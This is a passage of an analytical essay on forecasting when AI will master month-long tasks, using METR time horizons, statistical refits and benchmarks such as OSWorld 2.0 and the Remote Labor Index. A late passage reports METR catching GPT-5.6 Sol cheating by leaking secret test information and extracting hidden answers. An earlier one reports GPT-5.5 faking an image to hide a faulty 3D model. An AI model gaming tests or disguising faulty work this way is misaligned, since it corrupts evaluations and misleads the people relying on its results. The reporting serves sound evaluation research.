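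At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, METR's curve would rise from 50% to 80% success in about ten months. In Moss's model, the same rise takes 25 months, or 14 months with an accelerating trend that fits the same data equally well. If Moss is right, the estimate of 7.3 doublings is too low.

Two people who work on METR's estimates disputed this in the comments. Thomas Kwa pointed out that METR's curve already includes the hard tasks at each length, yet its 80% horizon for a leading system was 42 minutes, compared with about five minutes in Moss's model. The other, a statistician, suspected that Moss had counted errors in the guessed human times as real differences in difficulty. A model the statistician had built treated guessed times separately, and its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. Moss thought this might explain the gap. Moss's spread is therefore probably too wide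 for tasks with accurate times, though it may be realistic for month-long tasks that nobody has timed.

All these figures are for tasks like METR's, and differences between fields of work can add a great deal to the spread.

### Whether the pattern continues up to a month

The formula assumes that every doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from two weeks to a month. It also assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped both assumptions and estimated the relationship between length and difficulty from METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks.

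The researchers borrowed a method from educational testing called *item response theory*, which uses students' right and wrong answers to estimate both how hard each question is and how able each student is. The AI systems are the students, and the tasks are the questions. In their fuller model, a task's difficulty has one part that depends on its length, one that it shares with similar tasks, and one that is unique to it. They let difficulty rise with length along a flexible curve instead of a straight line, requiring only that longer tasks are never easier on average.

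They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, although the longest take fifteen times as long as the shortest. Outside this range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

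Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the bend was real by repeatedly fitting their models to four fifths of the task families (groups of similar tasks) and predicting the results on the remaining fifth. Both models had lower average errors than the straight line on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from systems of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the straight and bent curves nearly coincide, so the bend makes little difference to estimates of how today's systems perform on long tasks.

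*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala et al., 2026) estimated the difficulty of 170 METR tasks in much the same way and found that it rose linearly with the logarithm of human time. A straight line accounted for 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81). The two results are compatible, because a straight line can fit well overall across a range of lengths as wide as METR's and still miss a flat stretch in the middle.

The bend may partly reflect which tasks METR included. Kwa and colleagues noticed that success rates jump at about one minute, where METR's set of very short tasks ends and another set begins. If the harder kinds of short task are common just above one minute, difficulty would appear to level off for longer tasks.

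Nobody has data on the part of the curve that covers month-long tasks. METR's longest task in these data takes about 30 hours, and METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Reaching a month of work, or 167 hours, from 16 hours requires a tenfold extrapolation. The curve's flat stretch, from two-minute to half-hour tasks, covers a fifteenfold range, so a second one could easily fit in that gap. AI would then become able to do month-long tasks soon after two-day tasks, much as it did half-hour tasks soon after two-minute ones. The curve could also become steeper there, in which case AI would become able to do month-long tasks later than the trend suggests. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect the straight line to continue.

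A bend would change when AI begins to master month-long tasks. The spread of dates depends on how much those tasks differ in difficulty, which is also unknown. If long projects vary more than short exercises, the spread will be wider than the 7.3 doublings that the formula gives for every task length.

### Hard tasks and accumulated mistakes

AI may fail at long tasks simply because they offer more chances to go wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord developed this idea in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, published by Forethought in 2025. In his model, a system has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work a task contains. Its success rate therefore halves with each additional horizon's worth of work, from 50% at the horizon to 25% at twice the horizon and about 0.1% at ten times the horizon, where METR's formula gives 12%.

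If mistakes accumulate at the same rate in all month-long tasks, the model implies that AI has the same chance of completing each one. When its horizon reached a month, that chance would be 50%, so AI would reach the 50% standard on all of them at the same time. Success would still take about 4.5 doublings of the horizon to rise from 10% to 90%, but AI's reliability would improve equally on every task over that period.

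Ord's model puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, which is longer than Kwa and colleagues measured. Later analysts, including Ord, found that the data fit better if the failure rate declines as a task goes on. An AI that gets through the early stages of a project might therefore be less likely to fail in the later ones.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve can't support this conclusion. Suppose that the failure rate never changes during a task, but that AI has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and sixteen hours on the other half. Overall success falls from 73% on one-hour tasks to 58% on two-hour tasks, a loss of a fifth for one extra hour. It falls from 36% on eight-hour tasks to 25% on sixteen-hour tasks, a loss of less than a third for eight extra hours. The failure rate seems to decline only because almost all the successes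 on longer tasks come from the easier group.

Zhao proves that any curve of METR's type with a slope of up to 0.69 per doubling could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate. The same curve could also come from tasks whose failure rates rise as the work goes on. METR's average slope of 0.6 is within this range, so measuring the curve more accurately would not show which explanation is right.

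Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether success depends on luck or on lasting differences between tasks. At a system's horizon, where it succeeds half the time, two attempts at a task should both succeed 25% of the time if every task is equally hard and luck decides the result, or 50% of the time if the system always completes half the tasks and always fails the rest. With a slope of 0.6, Zhao's median estimates for the leading systems imply about 42 to 44%. This is much closer to what lasting differences would produce, and it fits GPT-5's results, though the estimates and those results both come from METR's data. This is good evidence against the idea that all month-long tasks will reach a 50% success rate at the same time.

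It is harder to tell whether AI becomes more likely to fail as a task goes on. None of Zhao's main analyses showed a declining failure rate for any system. In METR's older data, attempts made at separate times suggested a rising failure rate for all five leading systems. In the newer data, the basic analysis suggested a rising rate for nine of ten leading systems, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The results also depend on assumptions that Zhao could not check, such as that long tasks vary as much in difficulty as short ones.

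Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. Mistakes might compound, as when a programmer builds on a faulty design, or longer tasks might contain problems that are disproportionately hard for AI. If mistakes compound, an AI that learned to catch its own errors would improve at many month-long tasks at once, which would bring the dates when AI masters them closer together. But catching errors would not help with projects that contain a problem the AI can't solve, so AI would still master those later. METR's data can't separate these explanations because each task has only one length. To separate them, researchers would need to give AI shorter and longer versions of the same project, with several attempts at each.

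## Benchmark comparisons across different kinds of work

METR's curve implies a spread of about two years for month-long tasks that resemble METR's own. The program rewrite resembles them but the conference does not, so the time between AI mastering one and mastering the other also depends on how much AI's ability differs across kinds of work. In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons on nine existing *benchmarks* (standard sets of test tasks) that covered software, mathematics contests, science questions, operating a computer, driving and video.

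### How METR put nine benchmarks on one scale

METR ran almost no new tests and instead estimated time horizons from scores that others had published. Many benchmarks publish only the share of all tasks each AI system completed, and that one number can't determine both the horizon and the length slope. In those cases METR assumed the slope was 0.6, the average on its own suite, and solved for the horizon. On that suite, the resulting estimates were usually within 25% of those from the full method. They were less accurate on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems where success falls much more steeply with length, and high scores there led to overestimated horizons.

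The human times are rougher still. For one set of school mathematics problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself. For the AIME, an American contest with 15 questions in three hours, he assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, then divided each time by the chance that a strong contestant gets the question right. If the last question is also the longest, it takes about 24 minutes. A strong contestant has a 10% chance of solving it, so it counts as a four-hour task. Nobody spends four hours on it, so part of its estimated length reflects difficulty rather than time. Liu and colleagues criticise METR's comparison for relying on rules of thumb specific to each benchmark and on strong assumptions about how tasks are structured.

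In early 2025, the best systems had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or somewhat more on software, mathematics contests and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. The horizon on METR's software suite was in the middle of this group. The horizons differed by only about a factor of four, or two doublings, even though tasks such as chemistry questions and debugging have little in common. This is good evidence for Ngo's prediction that AI will master tasks of the same length closer together in time than their content would suggest.

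Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR used two benchmarks for it. In OSWorld, the AI works from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, while in WebArena it can read the underlying structure of web pages. In *Cross-domain time horizon*, a preliminary version of the comparison, Kwa guessed that the AI did poorly because it was bad at acting coherently. A commenter thought the more likely cause was trouble seeing the screen and controlling the mouse. OSWorld's makers did trace 75% of failures to inaccurate clicks, but that doesn't explain the poor results on WebArena.

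The selection of benchmarks also favoured AI. Nearly all of them are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train for, and METR notes that they mostly leave out the key skills of managers and nurses, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR expected time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold range is ten doublings, which would take more than three years at one doubling every four months.

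### Turning gaps into dates

The lag between two fields is the number of doublings between their horizons multiplied by the doubling time. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, the trailing field is about 23 months behind. This matches METR's estimate that computer use trailed the leading group by roughly two years.

The same arithmetic gives a date for a one-month (167-hour) horizon in each field. A 100-minute horizon must double 6.6 times to reach 167 hours. The table starts from round figures for March 2025 and assumes that each field's horizon keeps doubling at its current rate.

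| Field | 50% horizon in March 2025 | Doubling time | Months to a one-month horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests | 100 minutes | 3 months | 20 | late 2026 |
| Software | 100 minutes | 4 months | 27 | mid-2027 |
| Computer use | 2 minutes | 4 months | 49 | spring 2029 |
| Driving (Tesla) | 100 minutes | 20 months | 133 | 2036 |

Driving starts level with software but takes 11 years to reach month-long tasks, because Tesla's system was improving by only about 0.6 doublings a year. Growth rate matters more than starting point. Within the leading group, starting at 50 minutes instead of 200 adds eight months at four months per doubling. For a system that starts at 100 minutes, doubling every six months instead of every two adds more than two years.

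These dates are for the 50% horizon, and each field's tasks are also spread out around its date. If the horizon doubles every four months, METR's curve implies that AI would take 29 months to go from completing 10% of month-long software tasks to completing 90%. For an even mix of software and computer-use projects, with horizons that differ 50-fold, the same rise takes about 42 months. Adding a field where AI is far behind therefore widens the spread by less than the full lag, because the two fields' periods of progress overlap.

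The calculation treats every doubling as equally hard, but Nguyen and Fithian found that this isn't true for software tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Computer use was at the bottom of that range in 2025. If it follows the same pattern, its first few doublings should have come quickly, and the 23-month estimate of the lag is too high.

### Computer use since 2025

By June 2026, AI had nearly solved the original OSWorld. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from company documents, several models scored about 85% on the revised version, OSWorld-Verified. People in the original study scored 72%. But a typical OSWorld task takes a person only about two minutes.

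*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduces a harder test of 108 computer jobs that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the AI has to file an expense claim through an old reimbursement website. It must follow the company's guide, match receipts in an email account to charges in a bank account, and find an employee's details in a previous claim. A new message may arrive halfway through and change what the AI should claim. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, so the AI should ask the user before submitting.

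The best system in the June runs, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the jobs. Each job has 27 checkpoints on average, and the system earned 54.8% when XLANG Lab gave partial credit for the checkpoints it passed. In the breakdown by length, the two strongest models completed 20 to 24% of jobs shorter than 45 minutes. No model in the breakdown completed more than 10% of jobs lasting 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer job. Each group has so few jobs that the lack of completions among the longest ones could partly be bad luck, but the models clearly did worse on longer jobs.

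METR's shortcut converts these scores into rough time horizons. With a slope of 0.6, a 20.6% success rate on tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 20 minutes. The same model's 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, where the median task takes two minutes, implies a horizon of about 13 minutes. The two horizons are similar even though the tests differ greatly in difficulty, but both calculations use only the median task length and a slope taken from software tasks.

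On these figures, the computer-use horizon grew from about 2 minutes to between 13 and 20 minutes in 15 months, doubling about every five months. The software horizon was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model in the same line, so the gap was still at least 36-fold. One commenter on Kwa's preliminary results had noticed that horizons were growing faster in fields where they were short, which would eventually close such gaps. Up to June, computer use showed little sign of this faster growth, or of the quick early doublings that Nguyen and Fithian's curve would suggest. At four months per doubling, a 20-minute horizon would reach a month in mid-2029, close to the date in the table.

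*AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported a 73% "success rate" for an agent called Sai and 62.57% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but these look like partial-credit scores. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, scored 49.5% with partial credit in June and 13% without, and a rise to 62.57% is much more plausible from 49.5% than from 13%. If Sai did fully complete 73% of the jobs, its horizon would be about five hours, and most of the gap would have disappeared in two months.

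Organising a conference has a lot in common with the expense claim. For example, a speaker may email new dates while the organiser is filling in the hotel's booking form. XLANG Lab found that AI handled individual steps well but missed information that arrived during the job, guessed when it should have asked, and skipped checks. Rewriting a program gives AI fewer chances to make these mistakes, because the old version stays fixed and the new one can be compared against it.

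### Mathematics, science and robots since 2025

In the fields where AI was strongest in 2025, most benchmarks are now too easy to measure further progress. CodingFleet lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 94.5% on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions in METR's comparison. METR had already found that as scores on it rose, the time a question took humans stopped predicting whether AI would get it wrong. Once AI answers nearly every question correctly, the test can't be used to estimate a time horizon, and it doesn't measure whether AI can do a month of laboratory work.

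AI improved quickly at mathematics in the first half of 2026. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% at the start of the year. By June, Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about 75%. On METR's curve, the increase from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 would take 7.3 doublings of the time horizon, so either the horizon was doubling in less than a month or these problems vary much less in difficulty than METR's tasks do.

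So AI can master problems of one kind at almost the same time. But besides being similar in length, these problems all have definite answers that a computer can check, and none needs another person's cooperation.

The evidence on robots is mixed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. But Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that in each of the past 50 years, robots became able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, they would still be unable to do half of the remaining work after 34 years. The same study finds that robots can already do three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings.

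A steady 2% a year and a doubled score in one model generation can't both be good guides to the next decade. RoboDojo suggests that general-purpose models may soon make the historical rate out of date, but its results come from simulation and may not carry over to physical robots. Either way, the dates when AI masters month-long tasks would be far more spread out for a list that included building work than for a list of office work.

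### Where a month is the wrong unit

The 2036 date for driving is hard to interpret. METR based Tesla's horizon on how long the car drives between failures, so a one-month horizon would mean driving roughly 167 hours without a failure. This is a useful measure of reliability, but a month of driving isn't a one-month task, because it consists of separate trips that a hundred cars could make at once.

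Tesla may also be the wrong company to use. A commenter on *Cross-domain time horizon* argued that only the leader matters and asked for figures from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Kwa replied that Waymo doesn't publish how often people have to intervene. He had seen claims of one intervention every 17,000 miles but didn't believe them without a precise definition. At an average of 25 miles an hour, driving 17,000 miles would take 680 hours, or four working months. If the claim is roughly right, a car passed the one-month mark more than ten years before the table's date.

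Video length is a poor measure of task length for another reason, which is that a person doesn't need an hour to answer a question about an hour-long video. Kwa tried one such question and thought it would take about three minutes with a searchable transcript. In one benchmark that METR examined, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gradual decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video.

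METR then checked whether irrelevant footage was obscuring a stronger effect of video length. It ran a small OpenAI model on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks which parts of each video matter. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more reasoning steps. It stopped calculating horizons wherever most systems had a slope below 0.25 per doubling, because length then predicts too little about success.

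A job's price was also a poor substitute for how long it takes. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant link between a job's price and whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded at it.

### Thousands of office tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to ranking work by length. They asked whether AI masters tasks in a narrow range of lengths suddenly, like a breaking wave, or improves at tasks of all lengths together, like a rising tide. They started with O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to select tasks where AI could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to complete the task.

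The July 2026 version covers 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. For each example, five of 41 AI models wrote an answer of up to 700 words. Someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation, who wasn't told that AI had written the answers, rated from 1 to 9 whether a manager would accept them. A 7 meant that the answer met the minimum requirements without editing. The same person estimated how long the task takes. The median was 2.75 hours, a tenth of the ratings concerned tasks of 25 hours or more, and the longest tasks took over a week.

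Across all the models, 60% of answers were good enough to use without changes, and task length made very little difference. A task ten times as long was about 6.6 percentage points less likely to get an acceptable answer. Each doubling of task length raises the odds of failure by about 8% (a slope of about 0.08 in METR's units), compared with 80% on METR's tasks. METR would not calculate a time horizon from data with such a low slope.

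Mertens and colleagues report that the task length at a fixed success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which is faster than most estimates for software. But they warn against relying on this figure, because when success rates barely fall as tasks get longer, a tiny improvement greatly increases the task length at which models succeed 50% of the time. They prefer to measure progress by the success rate. The best models went from 60% to just over 70% on 90-minute tasks between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short tasks as on long ones.

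Their results give a very different kind of spread from METR's. With a doubling time of 2.7 months, month-long tasks would reach any given success rate only about 20 months after hour-long ones. Yet at the measured pace, going from 10% to 90% at any *one* length would take ten to twelve years. Month-long tasks would arrive over almost the same long period as hour-long tasks, and knowing a task's length would hardly help a forecaster at all. (The ten to twelve years is not a serious forecast. Run backwards, the same trend has AI doing a tenth of 90-minute office tasks in about 2018, well before ChatGPT.)

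Differences between occupations were larger than the effect of length:

| Job family | Acceptable answers | Change in log-odds of success for a task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | no clear change |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | no clear change |
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | −0.39 |
| Management | 56.0% | −0.28 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | −0.29 |
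| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | −0.34 |
| Legal | 49.8% | no clear change |

Success rates were rising by 8 to 10 points a year, so the 19-point gap between repair work and law amounts to about two years of progress. Repair comes first only because the study leaves out the physical part of the job. An AI that can write a mechanic's inspection report but can't replace the brakes can still score well. In about half of the 22 job families, the study found no statistically clear link between task length and success.

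### Why length mattered so little

Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data with their own method and found that the log-odds of success fell by 1.08 for each tenfold increase in task length, four times the 0.27 they found in their own data. METR's average slope is equivalent to about 2.0, and the refit may be flatter because it puts strong and weak systems on one curve. Mertens and colleagues then looked for a reason why the drop was steeper in METR's data than in theirs.

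METR's suite includes tasks that take seconds, which AI almost never fails, while the office tasks include none this short. But removing METR's shortest tasks only reduced the slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Inaccurate estimates of task length could also flatten a curve by putting easy and hard tasks at the wrong lengths. The researchers calculated that half of the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of at least 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Judging by METR's figures, its own staff's guesses are typically wrong by about a factor of two. Survey respondents may well guess worse than METR's staff, but probably not by enough.

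The low bar of "minimally sufficient" does not appear to explain the shallow curve. The curve was no steeper when the researchers required average quality, and it was slightly flatter when they required superior work. Higher standards reduced success on tasks of every length, not especially on long ones.

Mertens and colleagues think the difference most likely comes from the kind of task. METR's tasks have fairly definite solutions, which makes them "sharper", in Ngo's sense, than writing a report. That probably explains part of the difference.

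The format of the test seems at least as important. A person who needs a week to design a training programme spends most of it talking to staff, reading old material and revising drafts. In the survey, the AI got the relevant facts in 150 words and wrote at most 700, without opening a file or waiting for a reply. Its answer may be as good as what a person would have written by the end of the week, but the test left out most of the work that takes a person a week. The raters also judged only the text, and a plan that reads well may not work in practice.

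The study's curve puts the best models of mid-2024 at 44% on tasks of about five days, and extending it would put them only slightly lower on tasks of a month. Nobody who used those models would believe they could do two fifths of month-long office jobs to a manager's satisfaction. The study is good evidence that a task's length is a weak guide to whether AI can write an acceptable short document, but it is fairly weak evidence about whole projects.

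AI's scores on legal work can depend heavily on the format of the test. About half of the legal answers in the survey were acceptable, even though the average included many older and smaller models. On a benchmark that tests AI as a legal agent, Claude Fable 5 scored 13.3%, according to CodingFleet. The two tests contain different tasks, so the comparison is loose.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closer to testing whole projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected jobs that clients had paid for, including architectural drawings, animation, audio editing, data analysis and web applications. The 240 projects took humans a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The AI gets the client's brief and files and must deliver everything the client asked for. Human evaluators compare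 the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. By October 2026, the best models succeeded on about a fifth of projects, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*.

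Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, which is almost exactly the median length of an RLI project. It therefore completed about half of the software tasks of that length, but only 4% of the RLI projects. With METR's slope, that difference is equivalent to a 37-fold gap in horizon, or about 20 months of progress at four months per doubling. This is close to the gap for computer use and may have the same cause. Many RLI projects require work in specialised design software, and The Decoder describes operating such software as the greatest weakness of current agents.

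That weakness also meant that AI could not replace the human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety tried AI judges in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, but they overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold, according to The Decoder. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was faulty. A judge had to open the model to notice the fault, and the raters in the office-task survey had no such file to open.

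From October 2025 to October 2026, the odds of success on the RLI rose about tenfold. At that pace, AI would succeed on half of the projects around the middle of 2027 and would take about two years to go from 10% to 90% of them. That is much closer to the spread on METR's curve than to the ten or twelve years from the office survey. But part of the rise came from better working conditions for the agents. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, the newer agents had a second AI that acted as a demanding client and sent work back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on a project, three times the limit for the other models.

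The same report states that the rule "longer for people means harder for AI" holds in fields such as programming but did not hold on the RLI. This is consistent with the mix of projects, since a long data-analysis job may suit an AI better than a short jewellery-design job, and such differences between fields can outweigh the effect of length. The rule might still hold within data analysis or within animation, and a single average over 23 kinds of freelance work can't rule that out.

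Epoch AI found a similar gap between useful work and finished work when it tested models on its own staff's jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, Hong tested their successors and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). On Epoch's tasks, as on OSWorld 2.0, AI can do much of a job long before it can be trusted with all of it. A forecast for month-long projects can therefore shift by years depending on whether it counts useful partial work or only finished projects.

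### From hours to a month

None of these benchmarks contains enough month-long work to measure success on it. The average RLI project takes about a sixth of a month, and the typical OSWorld 2.0 job less than a hundredth. They do show fairly well how fields rank by AI performance on tasks lasting minutes to days. That ranking will hold for month-long work if the weaknesses behind it also matter in longer projects. This is plausible for computer use, since an AI that can't reliably submit one booking form won't do better when organising an event that requires forty.

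Short tests may exaggerate the gaps between when AI will master different month-long projects, because each test isolates one skill. A contest question needs only mathematics, whereas a month of work usually needs several skills, and AI can't finish it without all of them. If the last skill AI acquires is often the same one, many different projects will become possible at about the same time. For example, AI might master architecture, accounting and event planning within a year or two of each other, once it can use computers reliably. Program rewrites and mathematical proofs would come earlier because they don't need computer use.

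But computer use is only the slowest office skill measured here, and unmeasured skills could be slower. The RLI leaves out projects that involve talking to the client. OSWorld 2.0 includes a simulated user who answers questions, but only six of its 108 jobs test whether the AI asks when it should. None of the benchmarks tests whether AI can persuade a reluctant speaker or get three hosts to agree on what a conference is for. So the two-year lag of computer use behind software is more likely to be a minimum for the conference than an estimate.

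## Experiments on what makes tasks of equal length easy or hard for AI

Software and computer-use tasks differ in many ways, so the two-year lag between them doesn't show what makes computer use harder. A forecaster who knew the cause could use it to make predictions about month-long jobs that no benchmark covers, such as the conference. The cleanest way to find the cause would be to change one property of a task, keep everything else the same, and measure how often AI still succeeds.

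Researchers have rarely run experiments on what makes tasks of equal length easy or hard for AI. METR came closest when it scored AI work by two different standards and when it timed two groups of people on the same repair jobs. For most other task properties, researchers have compared tasks that also differ in other ways, or have only argued that the property should matter.

Kwa and colleagues found that tasks that take humans the same amount of time vary widely in difficulty for AI, and that different AI systems tend to fail at the same tasks. The correlation between systems averaged about 0.73, where 1 would mean that their results rose and fell together perfectly. Part of this correlation arises because every system does worse on long tasks, but length can't explain why the same eight-hour tasks are harder than others for different systems.

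### Messiness

METR uses *messiness* to mean the features of real work that tests tend to leave out. For the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 such features and scored all their tasks longer than a minute against the list. The features include whether a resource is limited, whether the task is novel, and whether the environment changes during the work. The conference would score on all three if the hosts had never held one before, since the budget is fixed and speakers drop out. The program rewrite would score on few of them.

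Among tasks that take people equally long, AI did worse on the messier ones. Messiness usually slows people down too, but a task's length already includes that extra time. The remaining difference is how much more trouble messiness causes AI than it causes people.

Kwa and colleagues also split the tasks into a messier group and a cleaner group and followed AI's progress on each over time. AI improved at a similar pace on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks, so messy tasks lagged behind clean ones by a roughly steady amount. METR's curve can be used to convert this lag into months. If AI completes half of the clean tasks of a given length but only 30% of the messy ones, the messy ones are 1.4 doublings behind, or five months at 3.6 months per doubling. If it completes only 5% of the messy ones, they are almost five doublings behind, or a year and a half.

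Applying this to the conference would be risky, because even the messiest tasks in METR's suite are tidy by comparison. *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Automatic scoring restricts the form a solution can take, which reduces the need for value judgments. Few of the tasks require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that the measure gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since AI improved at the messier tasks too, but the results cover only the tidier kinds of real work.

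The messiness result is also a correlation. Nobody took a clean task and made it messy, so the messier tasks may have been harder for some other reason, such as needing rarer knowledge. The total score also doesn't show which of the 16 features made the tasks harder. A researcher could find out by preparing two versions of the program rewrite, one in which the AI can run the old program at any time and one in which it has only a written description. It would also be easy to run the OSWorld 2.0 jobs without the messages that arrive halfway through.

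Failed attempts give some hints about what makes a task hard for AI. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering).

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
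| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

When they failed, GPT-4 mostly got stuck in loops, whereas o1 mostly stopped too soon. These results can't be compared directly, because o1 failed on harder tasks. The researchers noticed that AI still struggled when it got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information. These weaknesses could be connected to stopping early, since an agent that can't test its work may not realise that the work is unfinished. If so, messy tasks should have become easier as models learned to check their work, but the samples are small and both models are now old.

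### Knowing the project already

METR also tested AI agents on the repair jobs from its own software, which took contractors 5 to 18 times as long as staff. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the staff's times would. Because both groups did the same repairs, this is good evidence that AI resembles a skilled newcomer and that insiders' times make a job look easier for AI than it is.

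A ratio of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months of progress at the recent pace. If two equally difficult jobs are both labeled "one month", but an insider timed one and a newcomer timed the other, AI could master them about a year apart just because of who timed them. The ratio is probably smaller for month-long jobs, though.

The same problem can distort trends. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair jobs from large open-source programs, and found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's suite. The SWE-bench times are guesses at how long a maintainer would need. If they understate a newcomer's time mainly on the easy jobs, they make the horizons of weaker, earlier models look too short and the later growth look too fast.

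The repair experiment varied who did the timing but not what the AI knew, so it doesn't show whether an agent with the project's old bug reports and discussions would perform more like the staff. That would be worth testing because an employer can supply missing documents, but can't fix many of the other obstacles in this field.

### Passing the tests and doing the job well

An automatic test checks whether a program gives the right output, but the person who maintains the program also cares whether other people can understand the code. METR found that AI's performance "drops substantially" when its work is scored *holistically*, by a reviewer who judges it as a whole, instead of automatically. Changing the scoring standard doesn't change how long a task takes to attempt, so a gap of this kind has nothing to do with coherence over time.

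Part of the gap between the program rewrite and the conference may therefore come from how people judge them. A company might accept the rewrite as soon as it passes the tests. The conference has no such tests, so the hosts will judge it as a whole. If the company also asked its senior programmers whether they would be happy to maintain the new code, AI would master the rewrite later. As with Ngo's expert summary of a long book, the stricter standard would narrow the gap only by delaying the easier task.

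Automatic scores can also be too high because the AI cheats. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

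How well a task's answer is protected affects the task's measured difficulty, though it has little to do with the work. Of two tasks of the same length, the one with the less protected answer looks easier. METR has people check the attempts that its software flags, which takes time even for tasks of a few hours. The record of an attempt at a month-long task would presumably be far longer, and checking it properly could become a substantial job.

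### Judgment without quick feedback

A programmer finds out within seconds whether a change broke something, but someone who chooses a research direction may not know for a year whether it was a good one. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on this kind of judgment, alongside the longer software tasks on which they measured the 3.6-month doubling time. AI did worse on the judgment tasks than on coding, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

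In one experiment, models had to design new tests of AI ability, which METR's researchers then scored. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet according to the same account, METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements could be true if a design can be competent enough to pass the bar but still not worth running. They could also both be true if METR's staff were referring only to older models when they said the designs weren't useful. The first explanation seems more likely, since people who design tests for a living probably have plenty of competent ideas that they never use.

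On the first reading, the date a forecaster gives again depends on the standard used, because AI has just learned to produce competent designs and does not yet produce useful ones. The grades did rise within a year, so training has improved AI's judgment at least somewhat, or something else that METR's researchers can't easily distinguish from it.

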